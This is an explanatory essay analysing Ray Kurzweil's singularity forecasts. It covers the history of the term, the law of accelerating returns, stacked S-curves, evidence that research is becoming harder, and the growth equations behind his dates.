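# Kurzweil's technological singularity and the convergence of accelerating trends

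## What Kurzweil means by the singularity

The technological singularity is a predicted transition in which technology changes human life beyond recognition. Several writers have forecast one, on differing grounds, and Ray Kurzweil's forecast is the best known. In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), he argues that "convergent, exponential technological trends" are leading to a transition that will utterly transform humanity, and he expects it around 2045. He names three trends: computing power is becoming cheaper, scientists understand human biology better, and engineers can work at far smaller scales. He expects these trends to converge when nanotechnology connects human brains to artificial neurons running on remote computers, allowing people to merge with AI and think with millions of times the computing power that biology gave them.

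Kurzweil is an inventor who has worked in artificial intelligence for more than sixty years, including on text recognition, speech recognition and music synthesisers. In 2024 he was a principal researcher at Google, where he also held the title of AI Visionary.

Kurzweil has defined the Singularity in more than one way. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) called it a future period in which technological change is so rapid and so deep in its effects "that human life will be irreversibly transformed". The 2024 book describes an event, the merger with AI and the expansion of intelligence that follows. In *A singularity q + a*, Kurzweil (2005) said the Singularity arrives when technical progress is so fast that people with unenhanced brains cannot follow it. These definitions overlap but are not equivalent, since a society could lose track of its own technology before anybody had merged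 with a machine. Kurzweil expects the two to go together because he thinks people will enhance their own minds quickly enough to adapt. None of his definitions equates the Singularity with human-level AI, though many people now use the word that way. He expects human-level AI in 2029 and calls it "just the precursor".

### The history of the word

The word "singularity" entered discussion of technology through *John von Neumann* (Ulam, 1958), an obituary of the mathematician. Ulam recalled a conversation with his friend about the "ever accelerating progress of technology", which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race" beyond which human affairs could not continue as we know them. In mathematics, a function has an essential singularity at a point if, near that point, it neither settles on a value nor simply grows without limit. Ulam does not say whether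 von Neumann meant anything so exact. Kurzweil's 2005 book presents the remark as von Neumann's own words and takes it to mean that progress is exponential. Ulam's paraphrase uses only the word "accelerating", which also describes many curves that are not exponential.

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1965) imagined a machine that far surpasses every human being in all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better machine, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. He thought it more probable than not that somebody would build such a machine within the twentieth century.

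Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction novelist, applied the word "singularity" to the creation of greater-than-human intelligence. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry reproduces his recollection of first using "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982, along with his short piece in the January 1983 issue of *Omni* magazine. In that piece, he wrote that once people create intelligences greater than their own, history will reach a transition as impenetrable as the centre of a black hole. He was concerned partly as a novelist, because an intelligible story set more than a century ahead now needed an intervening nuclear war to hold technology back.

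The roboticist Hans Moravec (1988), in *Mind Children*, expected machines to reach human equivalence within forty years. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, explains how he made the estimate. He compared the retina, which detects edges and motion, with computer-vision programs that do roughly the same job, and got a figure of a billion operations a second. Scaling up by the number of neurons gave ten trillion for the whole brain. He then extended the historical fall in the cost of computing to estimate when a $10,000 computer would deliver that much, and got about 2020 or 2030. Kurzweil's later dates also rest on an estimate of the brain's power and a projection of computing costs.

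In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA symposium, Vinge (1993) predicted greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, mainly because computer hardware was improving steadily. He said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He also used the term differently from von Neumann, who appeared to be thinking of normal progress carried very far. For Vinge, superhuman intelligence was "the essence of the Singularity".

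Kurzweil developed his own account in books written over the same period. He ended *The Age of Intelligent Machines* (1990) with the prediction that machine intelligence would become indistinguishable from human intelligence in the first half of the twenty-first century, and he has said that he found it hard at the time to see beyond that point. During the 1990s he collected data on information technologies and formulated what he calls the law of accelerating returns, the claim that evolutionary processes, including technology, speed up because each stage supplies tools for the next. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he tried to describe life after human and machine thinking have blurred together. He combined the law, the term "singularity" and the date of 2045 into a single argument in the 2005 book, and in the 2024 book he maintains that events have kept to the schedule he gave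 in 2005.

### Three ideas under one name

By 2007, people used the word "singularity" for enough different claims that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on advanced AI, tried to sort them. In a post on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's blog (2007), he distinguishes three schools of thought and describes a modest claim and a strong claim for each.

Yudkowsky names Kurzweil as an advocate of accelerating change. The modest claim of this view is that technological change feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change is coming. The strong claim is that change follows smooth curves, typically exponential, so forecasters can predict with fair precision when new technologies will arrive.

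The event horizon is Vinge's idea. Minds better than human ones would produce a future different in kind from any that gadgets alone could produce. In its strong form, the idea is that people can't predict this future at all. To know where the chess computer Deep Blue will move, a person would have to play at Deep Blue's level, and to know what a superhuman mind will do in the world, a person would have to think at that mind's level.

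The idea of an intelligence explosion comes from Good, and Yudkowsky counts himself among its advocates. Intelligence produces technology, so a technology that raises intelligence creates a feedback loop. The strong claim adds that each improvement leads, on average, to more than one further improvement of similar size. Ability would then surge far beyond the human level before reaching physical limits.

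The modest claims support one another, but the strong ones are incompatible. For example, a forecaster might extend today's computing trend past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to predict what machines will be like in 2099. The strong event-horizon claim implies that nobody can know this, while the strong explosion claim implies that the trend line is too slow, because once machines do the research, progress runs at the speed of transistors rather than neurons.

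Kurzweil makes forecasts of this kind: he expects that by 2100 the machine part of human thinking will outstrip the unaided brain by a factor of "trillions of trillions". He emphasizes accelerating change and borrows weaker versions of the other two schools' ideas. He takes the horizon from Vinge, but calls it difficult, "although not impossible", to look beyond. He argues that people can reason about the far side of the Singularity just as physicists draw conclusions about the inside of black holes without having visited one. He takes the machine that redesigns itself from Good. Yudkowsky expects the redesign cycle to break with the old curve, while Kurzweil treats it as the means by which the existing acceleration continues after human brains have become too slow to sustain it. This removes the outright contradiction, but Kurzweil still has to explain why a trend that human engineers produced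 should determine the rate of progress once machines have replaced them.

People have since come to use "singularity" more in Good's sense. The philosopher David Chalmers notes at the start of *The Singularity* that the word now often means an intelligence explosion. A critic who refutes the explosion has therefore not necessarily refuted Kurzweil, and evidence for steady exponential trends does little by itself to support Good.

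### A metaphor without an infinity

Kurzweil says he uses "singularity" as a metaphor. In mathematics, the word refers to a point at which a function has no defined value. His example is y = 1/x, where y grows without limit as x shrinks towards zero and is undefined at zero. In physics, it refers to the infinitely dense point that theory places at the centre of a black hole. Kurzweil does not expect technological growth to become infinite. He wrote in 2005 that growth rates "will still be finite", although so steep that they will look like a vertical line to unenhanced people, and in the 2024 book he repeats that exponential growth does not imply infinity. He bases the metaphor on the black hole's event horizon, the boundary past which an outside observer cannot see.

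An exponential curve has no special point, unlike the function 1/x, which has one at x = 0. The date of 2045 therefore has to come from something other than the shape of the curve.

### Exponential growth and the "knee"

Linear growth adds a fixed amount in each period. Exponential growth multiplies by a fixed factor, and the usual way to state its speed is the doubling time, the time a quantity takes to double. If a quantity starts at N₀ and has a doubling time d, then after a time t it stands at

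N(t) = N₀ × 2^(t/d).

The table starts two quantities at 1. One grows by 1 a year and the other doubles every year.

| Year | Adds 1 a year | Doubles every year | Doubling quantity as a power of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 6 | 32 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 11 | 1,024 | 3.0 |
| 15 | 16 | 32,768 | 4.5 |
| 20 | 21 | 1,048,576 | 6.0 |

The last column explains the many logarithmic charts in Kurzweil's books. Each step up the vertical axis multiplies the value by ten, so height corresponds to the power of ten. The doubling quantity gains 1.5 steps every five years, so it forms a straight line. A steeper line means a shorter doubling time.

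Kurzweil thinks most forecasters go wrong because a short stretch of an exponential curve looks straight, and they extend it as a straight line. He calls this the "intuitive linear" view. One of his examples is the human genome. In 1990, he writes, sceptical biochemists had just spent a year transcribing one ten-thousandth of it and expected the whole genome to take a century or longer. At a constant pace it would have taken 10,000 years. If the yearly output doubles every year, the total after n years is 2ⁿ − 1 ten-thousandths, which passes the full genome during the fourteenth year, within the project's fifteen-year schedule.

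He also claims that exponential growth has a "knee", a stage when the trend becomes noticeable and soon after which it becomes explosive. In 2005 he wrote that both the capacity of information technology and the rate at which fundamental technical approaches replace one another were beginning to reach the knee. He illustrates it on a chart with a linear scale, where an arrow points to the bend in the curve.

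The apparent bend, or knee, in an exponential curve depends on the scale of the chart. The blog post *singularity is near* (September 2005) objected that exponential curves do not have knees, and the doubling quantity in the table can be used to check this. On a ten-year chart with an axis that runs up to 1,024, the line stays near the bottom until about year 7, when it reaches an eighth of the chart's height. On a twenty-year chart with an axis up to about a million, the apparent bend moves to year 17. Year 10, which was at the top of the smaller chart, is now a thousandth of the way up and looks flat. The curve always reaches an eighth of the full height three doubling times before the right-hand edge, so the knee will seem recent on a chart that ends today.

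Kevin Kelly, a writer on technology, made the same point against Kurzweil in "The Singularity Is Always Near", on his site The Technium. He argued that at any moment on an exponential curve, the take-off appears to be happening now. In *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, Kurzweil agrees that the curve for the number of internet nodes looks identical at every stage, but says its consequences differ, because going from 10 million nodes to 80 million changed the world in a way that the earlier doublings had not. This is a reasonable answer, but it makes the turning point depend on a threshold in the world rather than on the shape of the curve. The threshold might be enough connected computers for ordinary commerce, or enough computing to match a brain. Anyone predicting the date has to estimate that threshold separately, and an error in the estimate shifts the date.

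Theodore Modis, a physicist whose compilation of historical milestones Kurzweil uses in the 2005 book, argues in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* that natural growth processes that look exponential turn out to be S-curves, which start slowly, speed up and then level off at a limit. He takes the knee to be roughly the point where the S-curve starts to fall below the exponential. If so, the growth still to come is only about ten times the growth already achieved. Kurzweil means something else by the term, but a chart of the early years cannot show which of them is right, because the two curves nearly coincide there.

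### The argument in six steps

In 2005, Kurzweil presented his case as a long list of principles. They form six steps when ordered by how they depend on one another, and a reader can accept any step without accepting the next.

1. Each generation of technology supplies better tools for making the following one, so progress feeds back on itself and speeds up.
2. Because of this feedback, the power of information technologies, above all the computing that a fixed sum buys, grows exponentially, and the growth survives the exhaustion of any single technical approach.
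3. Genetics, nanotechnology and AI become information technologies in their turn. They take on the same pace of growth, and advances in one help the others along.
4. Machines reach human-level intelligence and begin to improve their own design, so that the speed of human thought no longer limits the speed of progress.
5. Extending the curves to the levels of computing that these changes require gives dates: 2029 for human-level AI and about 2045 for the Singularity.
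6. Past that date unenhanced people cannot follow what happens, although they can still work out some of it in advance.

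## Why each stage of technology is said to speed up the next

The first two steps of Kurzweil's case depend on the law of accelerating returns. Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, states it as a law about evolution in general, with living things and technology as two examples. He describes a basic feedback in which each stage supplies tools for the next, then adds several other claims, most of which need their own evidence.

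### The steps of the law

Kurzweil illustrates this feedback with examples from biology and engineering. DNA gave living things a protected record of their design, which further evolutionary experiments could build on. Once the body plans of animals had settled during the Cambrian explosion, organs such as the brain could develop more quickly. Engineers designed the first computers on paper and assembled them by hand. By the time Kurzweil restated the argument in *Kurzweil's Law (aka Law of Accelerating Returns)*, engineers were designing new computers with the help of existing ones, which worked out many of the details, and automated factories did most of the building.

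Kurzweil says that the "order" of an evolutionary process increases as the process continues. He defines order as how well information fits a purpose. In biology the purpose is survival, and in a program that evolves stock market strategies it is making money. Order differs from the quantity of information, because doubling the length of a recording of radiation from space adds data but no order. It also differs from complexity, because a simple theory that unites scattered ideas may fit its purpose better than a complicated one. The second law of thermodynamics implies that disorder in a closed system cannot decrease, but Kurzweil replies that evolution takes place in an open system and draws its variety from the disorder around it.

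Kurzweil holds that order grows exponentially, and that the "returns" of the process, such as its speed and cost-effectiveness, grow exponentially with it. When a technology becomes more cost-effective, people devote more money and effort to improving it. This additional feedback, he says, makes the rate of exponential growth itself grow exponentially. In computing, for example, manufacturers produce more chips each year as well as better ones.

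Finally, Kurzweil treats technology as a continuation of biological evolution by faster means. Technology began when a species evolved that combined reasoning with an opposable thumb. Other animals use tools, but in his view only humans keep a record of each stage and build on it. Market competition drives the acceleration without anyone having to aim for it. In passages on the *Law of Accelerating Returns* in his 2005 book, he describes tens of thousands of separate projects producing small advances, each with its own economic justification.

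### Whether the feedback is strong enough

People clearly use better tools to make better tools, but it is less clear how much this speeds them up. For growth to stay exponential, a computer that is twice as powerful must help engineers add twice as much power in the following year, which keeps the percentage gain constant. The mathematical model in the 2001 essay assumes this kind of proportion. If the remaining problems get harder as the tools improve, the same feedback could produce only steady progress, or progress that slows down.

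The feedback through resources depends on how buyers respond to lower prices. The economist John Quiggin (2005), in *Singularity draft review*, analyses this using the elasticity of demand for computing, which measures how strongly the quantity people buy responds to the price. If the price of computing halves and people buy three times as much, their spending rises by half. If they buy only one and a half times as much, their spending falls by a quarter. Kurzweil needs spending to rise, which requires an elasticity above one. Quiggin judged that it was only slightly above one, so the feedback was real but weak. He reasoned that information technology had taken a larger share of investment, but the industries driven mainly by it were still a small part of the economy.

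The claim that order grows exponentially is harder to test because Kurzweil gives no unit for order, so we can't tell when it has doubled. Profit could serve as a score for the stock-market program, but the purpose of living things is survival, and bacteria survive at least as well as people do. No common scale measures the order in DNA, a brain and a microchip. The figures in Kurzweil's essay measure returns, mainly speed and cost, so order is an interpretation of those figures and adds no evidence.

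The argument also depends little on the link to biology, since a reader could reject that link and still accept that computers help engineers design better computers. Mutations arise without foresight, whereas engineers choose what to try, so technology might speed up for reasons that do not apply to living things.

### How S-curves are stacked

Kurzweil agrees that no single technology grows exponentially forever. Each paradigm, his word for one technical approach to a task, follows an S-curve and levels off as it exhausts its potential. A different approach then replaces it and begins its own S-curve. The long exponential trend consists of this "cascade of S-curves".

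Computing is Kurzweil's main example. It began with electromechanical calculators like those the US Census used in 1890, followed in turn by machines built from relays, vacuum tubes, individual transistors, and integrated circuits. During the 1950s engineers shrank vacuum tubes until they could make them no smaller and still maintain the vacuum. Computers continued to improve because transistors took over. Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, describes only integrated circuits. He regards Moore's law as an S-curve and the growth of computation as a continuing exponential.

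Fisher and Severini (2025) note in *Making AI Inevitable* that Vinge, unlike Kurzweil, did not separate the path of a single technology from the path of the whole succession. The distinction protects Kurzweil from the common objection that transistors cannot become smaller than atoms. That limit means only that one paradigm will end, which Kurzweil himself predicted.

However, a series of S-curves does not have to add up to an exponential. If each paradigm lasts twenty years and multiplies performance by 1,000, three in a row multiply it by a billion in sixty years, and the overall trend is exponential. If the first paradigm lasts twenty years but each later one takes twice as long as the one before, the same billionfold gain takes 140 years, and growth keeps slowing down. If each twenty-year paradigm only adds a fixed amount, the overall trend is a straight line. Kurzweil's conclusion therefore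 requires each new paradigm to multiply performance by a similar factor, at regular or shrinking intervals.

### Why a successor should arrive on time

Kurzweil's explanation is economic. When progress within a paradigm begins to level off, pressure for a replacement builds and research money goes to the alternatives. By then the next paradigm is generally already in use in some niche. Around 1960, when vacuum tubes had reached their limit, transistors already had a strong market in portable radios. Sales in such a niche pay for the early development of a technology that cannot yet compete elsewhere.

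This explains why people search for a successor and why one that exists can spread quickly, but not why there should always be one to find or why it should be affordable. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that Moore's law would end no later than 2019, and he thought it "obvious" that three-dimensional circuits would come next, with carbon nanotubes as one way to build them. His 2024 book still places the transistor's physical limits and its successors in the future. The fifth paradigm has lasted longer than he expected, which helped the trend but leaves only four replacements on record.

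Kurzweil finds it remarkable that the chaos of innovation and competition produces such smooth curves. Within a paradigm, progress is smooth because thousands of projects contribute small improvements, and delays in some offset good luck in others. An insurer can similarly predict the number of deaths in a city without predicting any particular one. This doesn't explain why whole paradigms would be replaced on schedule, because four replacements are too few to average out. If each replacement had only an even chance of arriving on time, all four would still do so in one technology out of sixteen, and anyone who looked back over many technologies would probably find such a case.

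### Technologies that stalled

Aircraft speed once looked like a cascade of S-curves too. Propeller aircraft approached their limit, jets replaced them, and supersonic jets followed. The American military's SR-71 Blackbird set the speed record for a jet aircraft in 1976, and it still stands. Concorde carried passengers at about twice the speed of sound from 1976 until 2003, and no airliner has replaced it. Engineers knew how to build faster aircraft, but airlines had little use for them at the price.

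Quiggin extended the point to transport in general. He wrote that Americans were spending more time in their cars than a generation earlier, and in many cases travelling more slowly. He also noted that his copy of Kurzweil's book had spent six weeks in the post, about as long as a steamship would have taken in his great-grandfather's day. (A reader replied that publishing contracts had caused the delay, since a local publisher could have supplied the book much sooner.)

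Kurzweil could answer that speed is the wrong measure. In the 2001 essay he complains that productivity statistics miss improvements in the safety, reliability and features of cars, and aircraft have improved in similar ways. These improvements are progress, but they do not establish exponential growth. Anyone who can pick the measure after seeing the results can find progress in almost any technology. A proper test would name the technologies and measures beforehand, then count how many technologies improved exponentially. Kurzweil instead presents trends that fit, including computer memory, communication speeds, internet hosts and DNA sequencing.

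Kurzweil has also narrowed the law. In 2001 he applied it to "all of technology", although he said it could be measured precisely in information technologies. In the 2024 book he states it for information technologies, which become exponentially cheaper because each advance makes the next one easier to design. Under this wording, aircraft no longer count against the law. But the law also does not apply to medicine or manufacturing until they become information technologies, and Kurzweil has to show separately that they will.

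It is doubtful that "law" is the right word. In a single sentence of the 2005 book, Kurzweil says that the law describes the acceleration of technology and that this acceleration is the law's "inevitable result". But a description cannot make anything inevitable. Only the mechanism behind the acceleration could do that, and it depends on buyers, research money and the existence of successor technologies. Fisher and Severini recall that in 1904 the historian Henry Adams derived a "Law of Acceleration" from the doubling rate of coal extraction. He later extended it to thought and predicted that progress would resemble a straight line to infinity by 2025 at the latest. Adams had found a real trend, but it held for one resource over one period. Kurzweil has more data and a better mechanism, but he too has found only a regularity in a chosen group of technologies.

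### The research effort behind the trend

If better tools made each new advance easier, a constant number of researchers should be able to keep a technology growing at a constant percentage rate. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) tested this for a range of industries, products and firms in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*. They treat the growth rate as the effective number of researchers multiplied by the productivity of their research. They estimate the number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wages of highly skilled workers, then divide the growth rate by that number to get research productivity.

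Moore's law is one of the main cases Bloom and colleagues studied. Chip density kept doubling about every two years, but the number of researchers needed to sustain that pace rose to more than 18 times its early 1970s level. Since the growth rate stayed about the same, research productivity fell by the same factor, halving about every ten years over roughly four decades. Bloom and colleagues found the same pattern everywhere they looked.

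The table illustrates the consequences with rounded figures. It assumes that research productivity halves with every five doublings of chip density. In one case research effort doubles every decade, roughly as it did in the chip industry, and in the other it stays constant.

| Doublings of chip density | Density compared with the start | Years needed if effort doubles every decade | Years needed if effort stays fixed |
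|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 times | 10 | 14 |
| 10 | 1,024 times | 20 | 43 |
| 15 | 32,768 times | 30 | 101 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 times | 40 | 216 |

When effort doubles every decade, it exactly offsets the fall in productivity, and density grows exponentially. When effort stays fixed, density still rises, but each set of five doublings takes twice as long as the one before. For the industry that kept hiring, density plotted on a logarithmic scale would form a straight line, but the chart would not show how many more people that growth required.

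These findings are partly consistent with Kurzweil's claim that a successful technology attracts more resources. But he expects the extra resources to raise the growth rate, whereas an 18-fold increase in research effort only kept the doubling time for chip density about the same. Chip designers' tools also improved enormously over the same decades, yet each researcher achieved a smaller percentage gain. This evidence suggests that feedback from better tools was too weak to sustain exponential growth without hiring more researchers.

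Kurzweil has two possible defences. First, he prefers to measure the computing speed that a fixed sum buys. This includes improvements in computer design that chip density leaves out, so some of the research may have produced gains that Bloom and colleagues did not count. Second, he would expect returns on research to fall as a paradigm ages, though this is less convincing for the other industries unless all their paradigms happened to be ageing at once.

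Other economists have debated how to interpret the result. A comment in Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* accepts that ideas are getting harder to find if the benchmark is the percentage growth that a given number of researchers produces, but questions that benchmark. After twenty doublings, the next doubling adds about a million times as many transistors to a chip as the first did. With 18 times as many researchers, each accounts for nearly 60,000 times as many added transistors, so researchers have become far more productive in absolute terms. But percentages are the right benchmark for testing Kurzweil, because he claims that growth is exponential and says innovators try to improve things by multiples. In *Innovation gets (mostly) harder*, Matt Clancy, who reviews research on innovation, compares the chip evidence with findings from other papers and agrees with the main finding that improvements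 in varied fields take more and more research.

The number of human researchers cannot double every decade indefinitely. Growth will eventually slow unless something other than people supplies the additional effort, and Kurzweil expects intelligent machines to supply it.

### The distant limits of computation

Critics often object that every exponential trend ends when resources run out, as when rabbits in a new habitat multiply until food and space run short. Kurzweil replies that an evolutionary process draws on two resources that are "relatively unbounded". The first is its own growing order, which provides better tools at each stage. The second is the variety in its surroundings, which in technology comes from human ingenuity and changing markets. He accepts that matter and energy can do only so much computing. In 2001 he thought that technology would not approach this limit during this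 century, but that it would become an issue within a couple of centuries.

Tyler Emerson, defending Kurzweil in the comments below Quiggin's review, quotes figures for this ceiling from the 2005 book. The particles in a rock weighing about a kilogram could perform some 10⁴² calculations per second (cps) if they were organised for computing. The physicist Seth Lloyd calculated an upper bound of about 10⁵⁰ cps for a one-kilogram, one-litre computer. Emerson compares these figures with the 10¹⁶ cps of a supercomputer that Japan was then planning. Getting from 10¹⁶ to 10⁵⁰ would take about 113 doublings, which is more than a century even at one doubling a year.

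This is a good answer to the objection that the laws of physics will soon stop computers from improving, but it doesn't show that engineers will get anywhere near those limits. In *The Singularity Is Far*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson grants that Kurzweil knows every exponential is really an S-curve or something like it, but he disagrees that present trends will continue almost unabated until they reach fundamental limits. Aircraft speeds stopped rising even though light travels roughly 300,000 times faster than the Blackbird did in 1976, because flying faster became too expensive long before physics forbade it. Computing could meet a similar limit. Kurzweil counts human ingenuity among his relatively unbounded resources, but the chip industry has needed more of it for every doubling.

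## Exponential, double exponential and infinite growth

Feedback from better tools can produce growth that slows down, continues at a constant percentage rate, or would reach infinity on a definite date, depending on how much each gain adds to the next. Kurzweil models this feedback with simple equations in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, the appendix to his 2005 book. Small changes to these equations move the predicted dates by decades or centuries.

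### The basic model

The model follows two quantities. V is the power of computing, in calculations per second for a fixed cost. W is "world knowledge", meaning what people know about designing and building computers. Kurzweil first assumes that computing power is proportional to knowledge:

V = c₁W.

He then assumes that the rate at which people add knowledge is proportional to computing power:

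dW/dt = c₂V.

Here c₁ and c₂ are constants, and dW/dt is the amount of knowledge added per year. Putting the first equation into the second gives dW/dt = c₁c₂W. Each year's addition is then a fixed percentage of the existing knowledge, so knowledge grows exponentially from its starting level W₀:

W = W₀e^(c₁c₂t).

The doubling time is about 0.69 divided by c₁c₂. If c₁c₂ is 0.35 per year, for example, knowledge and computing power both double about every two years.

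Kurzweil calls the first assumption conservative, because innovations tend to multiply one another's effects. If a better type of circuit doubles a computer's speed and a better processor design doubles it again, the computer becomes four times as fast. The second assumption is less cautious, since it doesn't allow for discoveries becoming harder to make.

### How growing budgets add a second exponential

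Kurzweil's data on computing show the doubling time itself getting shorter. By his account, the computing power that a fixed sum buys took three years to double in the early 1900s, two years by about 1950, and only one year by the time he wrote. He explains this by adding N, the resources that people devote to computing, and assuming that N also grows exponentially:

N = c₃e^(c₄t).

Knowledge now grows in proportion to both resources and computing power, so dW/dt = c₂NV. If W₀ is again the starting level, the solution is

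W = W₀ exp[(c₁c₂c₃/c₄)(e^(c₄t) − 1)].

This is double exponential growth, with one exponential inside the exponent of another. The percentage growth rate of knowledge is c₁c₂N, so it rises in proportion to resources, N. Growth therefore stays double exponential only while resources keep growing exponentially. If N stays constant, so does the growth rate, and the result is simple exponential growth.

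If spending rises by a fixed amount each year, growth is faster than exponential but slower than double exponential, with t² in the exponent. Kurzweil's 2001 essay gave a formula of this kind, (b^(ct))^(dt), which simplifies to b^(cdt²), but called it a double exponential. The 2005 appendix has the correct double exponential form.

The corrected model also predicts far too much acceleration. Since the growth rate is proportional to N, tripling the resources cuts the doubling time from three years to one. Spending on computing rose much more than threefold during the twentieth century, and Kurzweil put it at about a trillion dollars a year by 2005. Even if spending had only doubled every decade, it would have grown about a thousandfold in a century, and the model's doubling time would have fallen from three years to about a day. Extra resources must therefore have produced much less acceleration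 than the model predicts, as Bloom and colleagues found in the chip industry.

### What the strength of the feedback decides

A more general equation drops the assumption that knowledge and the rate of discovery rise in strict proportion:

dW/dt = kW^a.

The constant k sets the initial pace, and the exponent a measures the strength of the feedback. If a is 1, a society with twice the knowledge makes discoveries twice as fast. If a is 0.5, it makes them about 1.4 times as fast, and if a is 2, four times as fast. For any value other than 1, the solution is

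W = [W₀^(1−a) − k(a−1)t]^(−1/(a−1)).

When a is below 1, knowledge keeps growing but more slowly than any exponential. When a equals 1, growth is exponential. When a is above 1, the expression in square brackets shrinks to zero, and W becomes infinite at the time

T = 1/(k(a−1)W₀^(a−1)).

Suppose k is 0.05 per year and W₀ is 1, so that knowledge starts out growing by about 5% a year whatever the value of a. Knowledge then becomes infinite after 200 years if a is 1.1, 100 years if a is 1.2, and 40 years if a is 1.5. The table shows how knowledge grows for values of a just below, at and just above 1.

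| Years | a = 0.9 | a = 1 | a = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.59 | 2.72 | 2.87 |
| 50 | 9.3 | 12.2 | 17.8 |
| 100 | 57.7 | 148 | 1,024 |
| 150 | 269 | 1,808 | 1,048,576 |
| 200 | 1,024 | 22,026 | infinite |

After twenty years the outer two values are within about 6% of the middle one. Nobody can measure the world's technical knowledge that precisely, so twenty years of noisy data could hardly show whether growth would slow down, stay exponential or become infinite.

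In practice the problem is worse, because a forecaster has to estimate k from the same data. An exponential curve with k = 0.0527 also reaches 2.87 after twenty years, and after ten years it differs from the curve for a = 1.1 by only 1.4%. A forecaster could fit either curve to the twenty-year record, but only the curve for a = 1.1 ever becomes infinite, 180 years after the record ends. This is the main mathematical reason the timing of a singularity is so hard to predict, and the same uncertainty affects models in which machines take over AI research.

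Adding resources, N, to this equation as well gives dW/dt = kNW^a. The long-run growth of W then depends on both the exponent a and the resources N.

| Exponent a | Resources stay fixed | Resources grow exponentially |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | Slower than exponential | Exponential |
| Equal to 1 | Exponential | Double exponential |
| Above 1 | Infinite at a finite date | Infinite at an earlier date |

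The chip industry fits the top row. Its research productivity halved with every five doublings of chip density, which corresponds to *a* = 0.8, so the industry needed exponentially growing resources to achieve even the first level of exponential growth.

### Why Kurzweil rejects infinite growth

Kurzweil knows that stronger feedback leads to infinite growth. In the appendix, he includes the power law and notes that even the "modest" case of a = 2 produces a mathematical singularity. He also considers a rate of discovery that grows exponentially with knowledge, dW/dt = C^W with C above 1, which makes knowledge infinite at a finite time too. He mentions this equation because many innovations multiply the rate of progress rather than adding to it, which was also his reason for calling the basic model conservative. Taken at face value, that argument supports the equations with infinite growth,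 which he goes on to reject.

Kurzweil gives two reasons for rejecting models of infinite growth. He finds it "hard to imagine infinite knowledge" when matter and energy are apparently finite, and he thinks the trends so far match a double exponential. The first reason applies equally to exponential and double exponential growth, because finite matter and energy also prevent those from continuing forever. Knowledge could still follow a curve that heads for infinity until some limit stops it. The second reason depends on data, which would have to be very good to distinguish such a curve from a double exponential.

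Kurzweil also derives double exponential growth in a way that needs no growing budgets. He compares knowledge to a network such as the internet. Robert Metcalfe, who invented the Ethernet system for connecting computers, proposed that the value of a network with n users is proportional to n². Kurzweil thinks this is too high, because a doubling of the internet does not double its value to each user. He estimates the value to each user as log n, which makes the total n log n. Applied to knowledge, this gives

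dW/dt = W + W ln W,

where ln W is the natural logarithm of W. The solution has the form exp(Ce^t − 1), which is a double exponential. (The appendix prints exp(e^t), which solves the equation without the first W, but the kind of growth is the same.)

Under Metcalfe's n² rule, the equation becomes dW/dt = W² and knowledge reaches infinity at a finite date, whereas under the n log n rule it stays finite at every date. Kurzweil's equation lies between the case a = 1 and every case with a > 1, because the logarithm of W eventually grows more slowly than any positive power of W. His argument about internet users is plausible, but he offers no evidence that pieces of knowledge combine at the same rate as users of a network.

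### Twenty thousand years of progress in a century

Kurzweil's most quoted statement about the pace of change uses a simpler rule, ordinary exponential growth. In 2005 he wrote that the paradigm-shift rate doubles every decade, so the twenty-first century will bring about 20,000 years of progress "when measured by today's rate of progress". He took the rate in 2000 as his unit.

The figure of 20,000 follows if every decade runs at the rate that it reaches only at its end. The first decade then counts double, the second counts four times, and the tenth counts 1,024 times:

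10 × (2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024) = 20,460 years.

If the rate instead rises continuously, the total is about 14,800 years, and counting each decade at its opening rate gives 10,230. Kurzweil's other figures also follow the end-of-decade method. He expected a century's worth of progress in 25 years, whereas continuous doubling takes about 30. He equated the twentieth century's progress with about twenty years at the 2000 rate, but continuous doubling gives about fourteen. His claim that the twenty-first century will see about a thousand times as much progress as the twentieth holds under all three methods, because ten doublings multiply the total by 1,024.

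*Kurzweil's Law* (2005), the Long Now Foundation's summary of a talk by Kurzweil, says that the next 90 years will bring changes "equivalent to the last 10,000 years". If the rate of progress doubles every decade and each decade is counted at its final rate, nine decades add up to 10,220 years of progress at the current rate, so the intended claim was probably 10,000 years at the current rate. The claim as worded is much weaker, because if the rate has always doubled every decade, all past progress adds up to only about fourteen years at the current rate, and the next ten years would match it.

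The total also depends heavily on the last few doublings, since half of the 20,460 years fall in the 2090s. If the rate kept doubling until 2050 and then stayed at 32 times its level in 2000, the century would bring about 2,050 years of progress, a tenth of Kurzweil's figure. In *celebrating* (2020), a selection of essays for the book's fifteenth anniversary, he repeated the 20,000-year figure. He has not defined a year of progress in a way that would let anyone measure the world's progress since 2000.

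The historian Michael Bess thinks this reasoning leads to absurdity. Kurzweil wrote that people would make another twenty years of progress by 2014, and "then do the same again in only seven years". Bess extends the series in *Appendix L*, an online supplement to a book, by halving the interval each time: 14 years, 7, 3.5, 1.75 and so on. After about 27 years, the series reaches its fifteenth interval, when all the technological change of the twentieth century would have to fit into roughly eight hours.

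Bess has extended the series incorrectly, although the mistake is easy to make from Kurzweil's wording. Intervals that keep halving from 14 years add up to 28 years, so an unlimited number of them would fit in before 2028. Growth would then reach infinity at a finite date, which Kurzweil rejects. When the rate of progress doubles every decade, successive blocks of twenty years' progress take about 12.5, 6.6, 4.5, 3.4 and 2.8 years. The second interval is roughly half the first, but later ones shrink by less and less. A block would not shrink to eight hours until about 2144.

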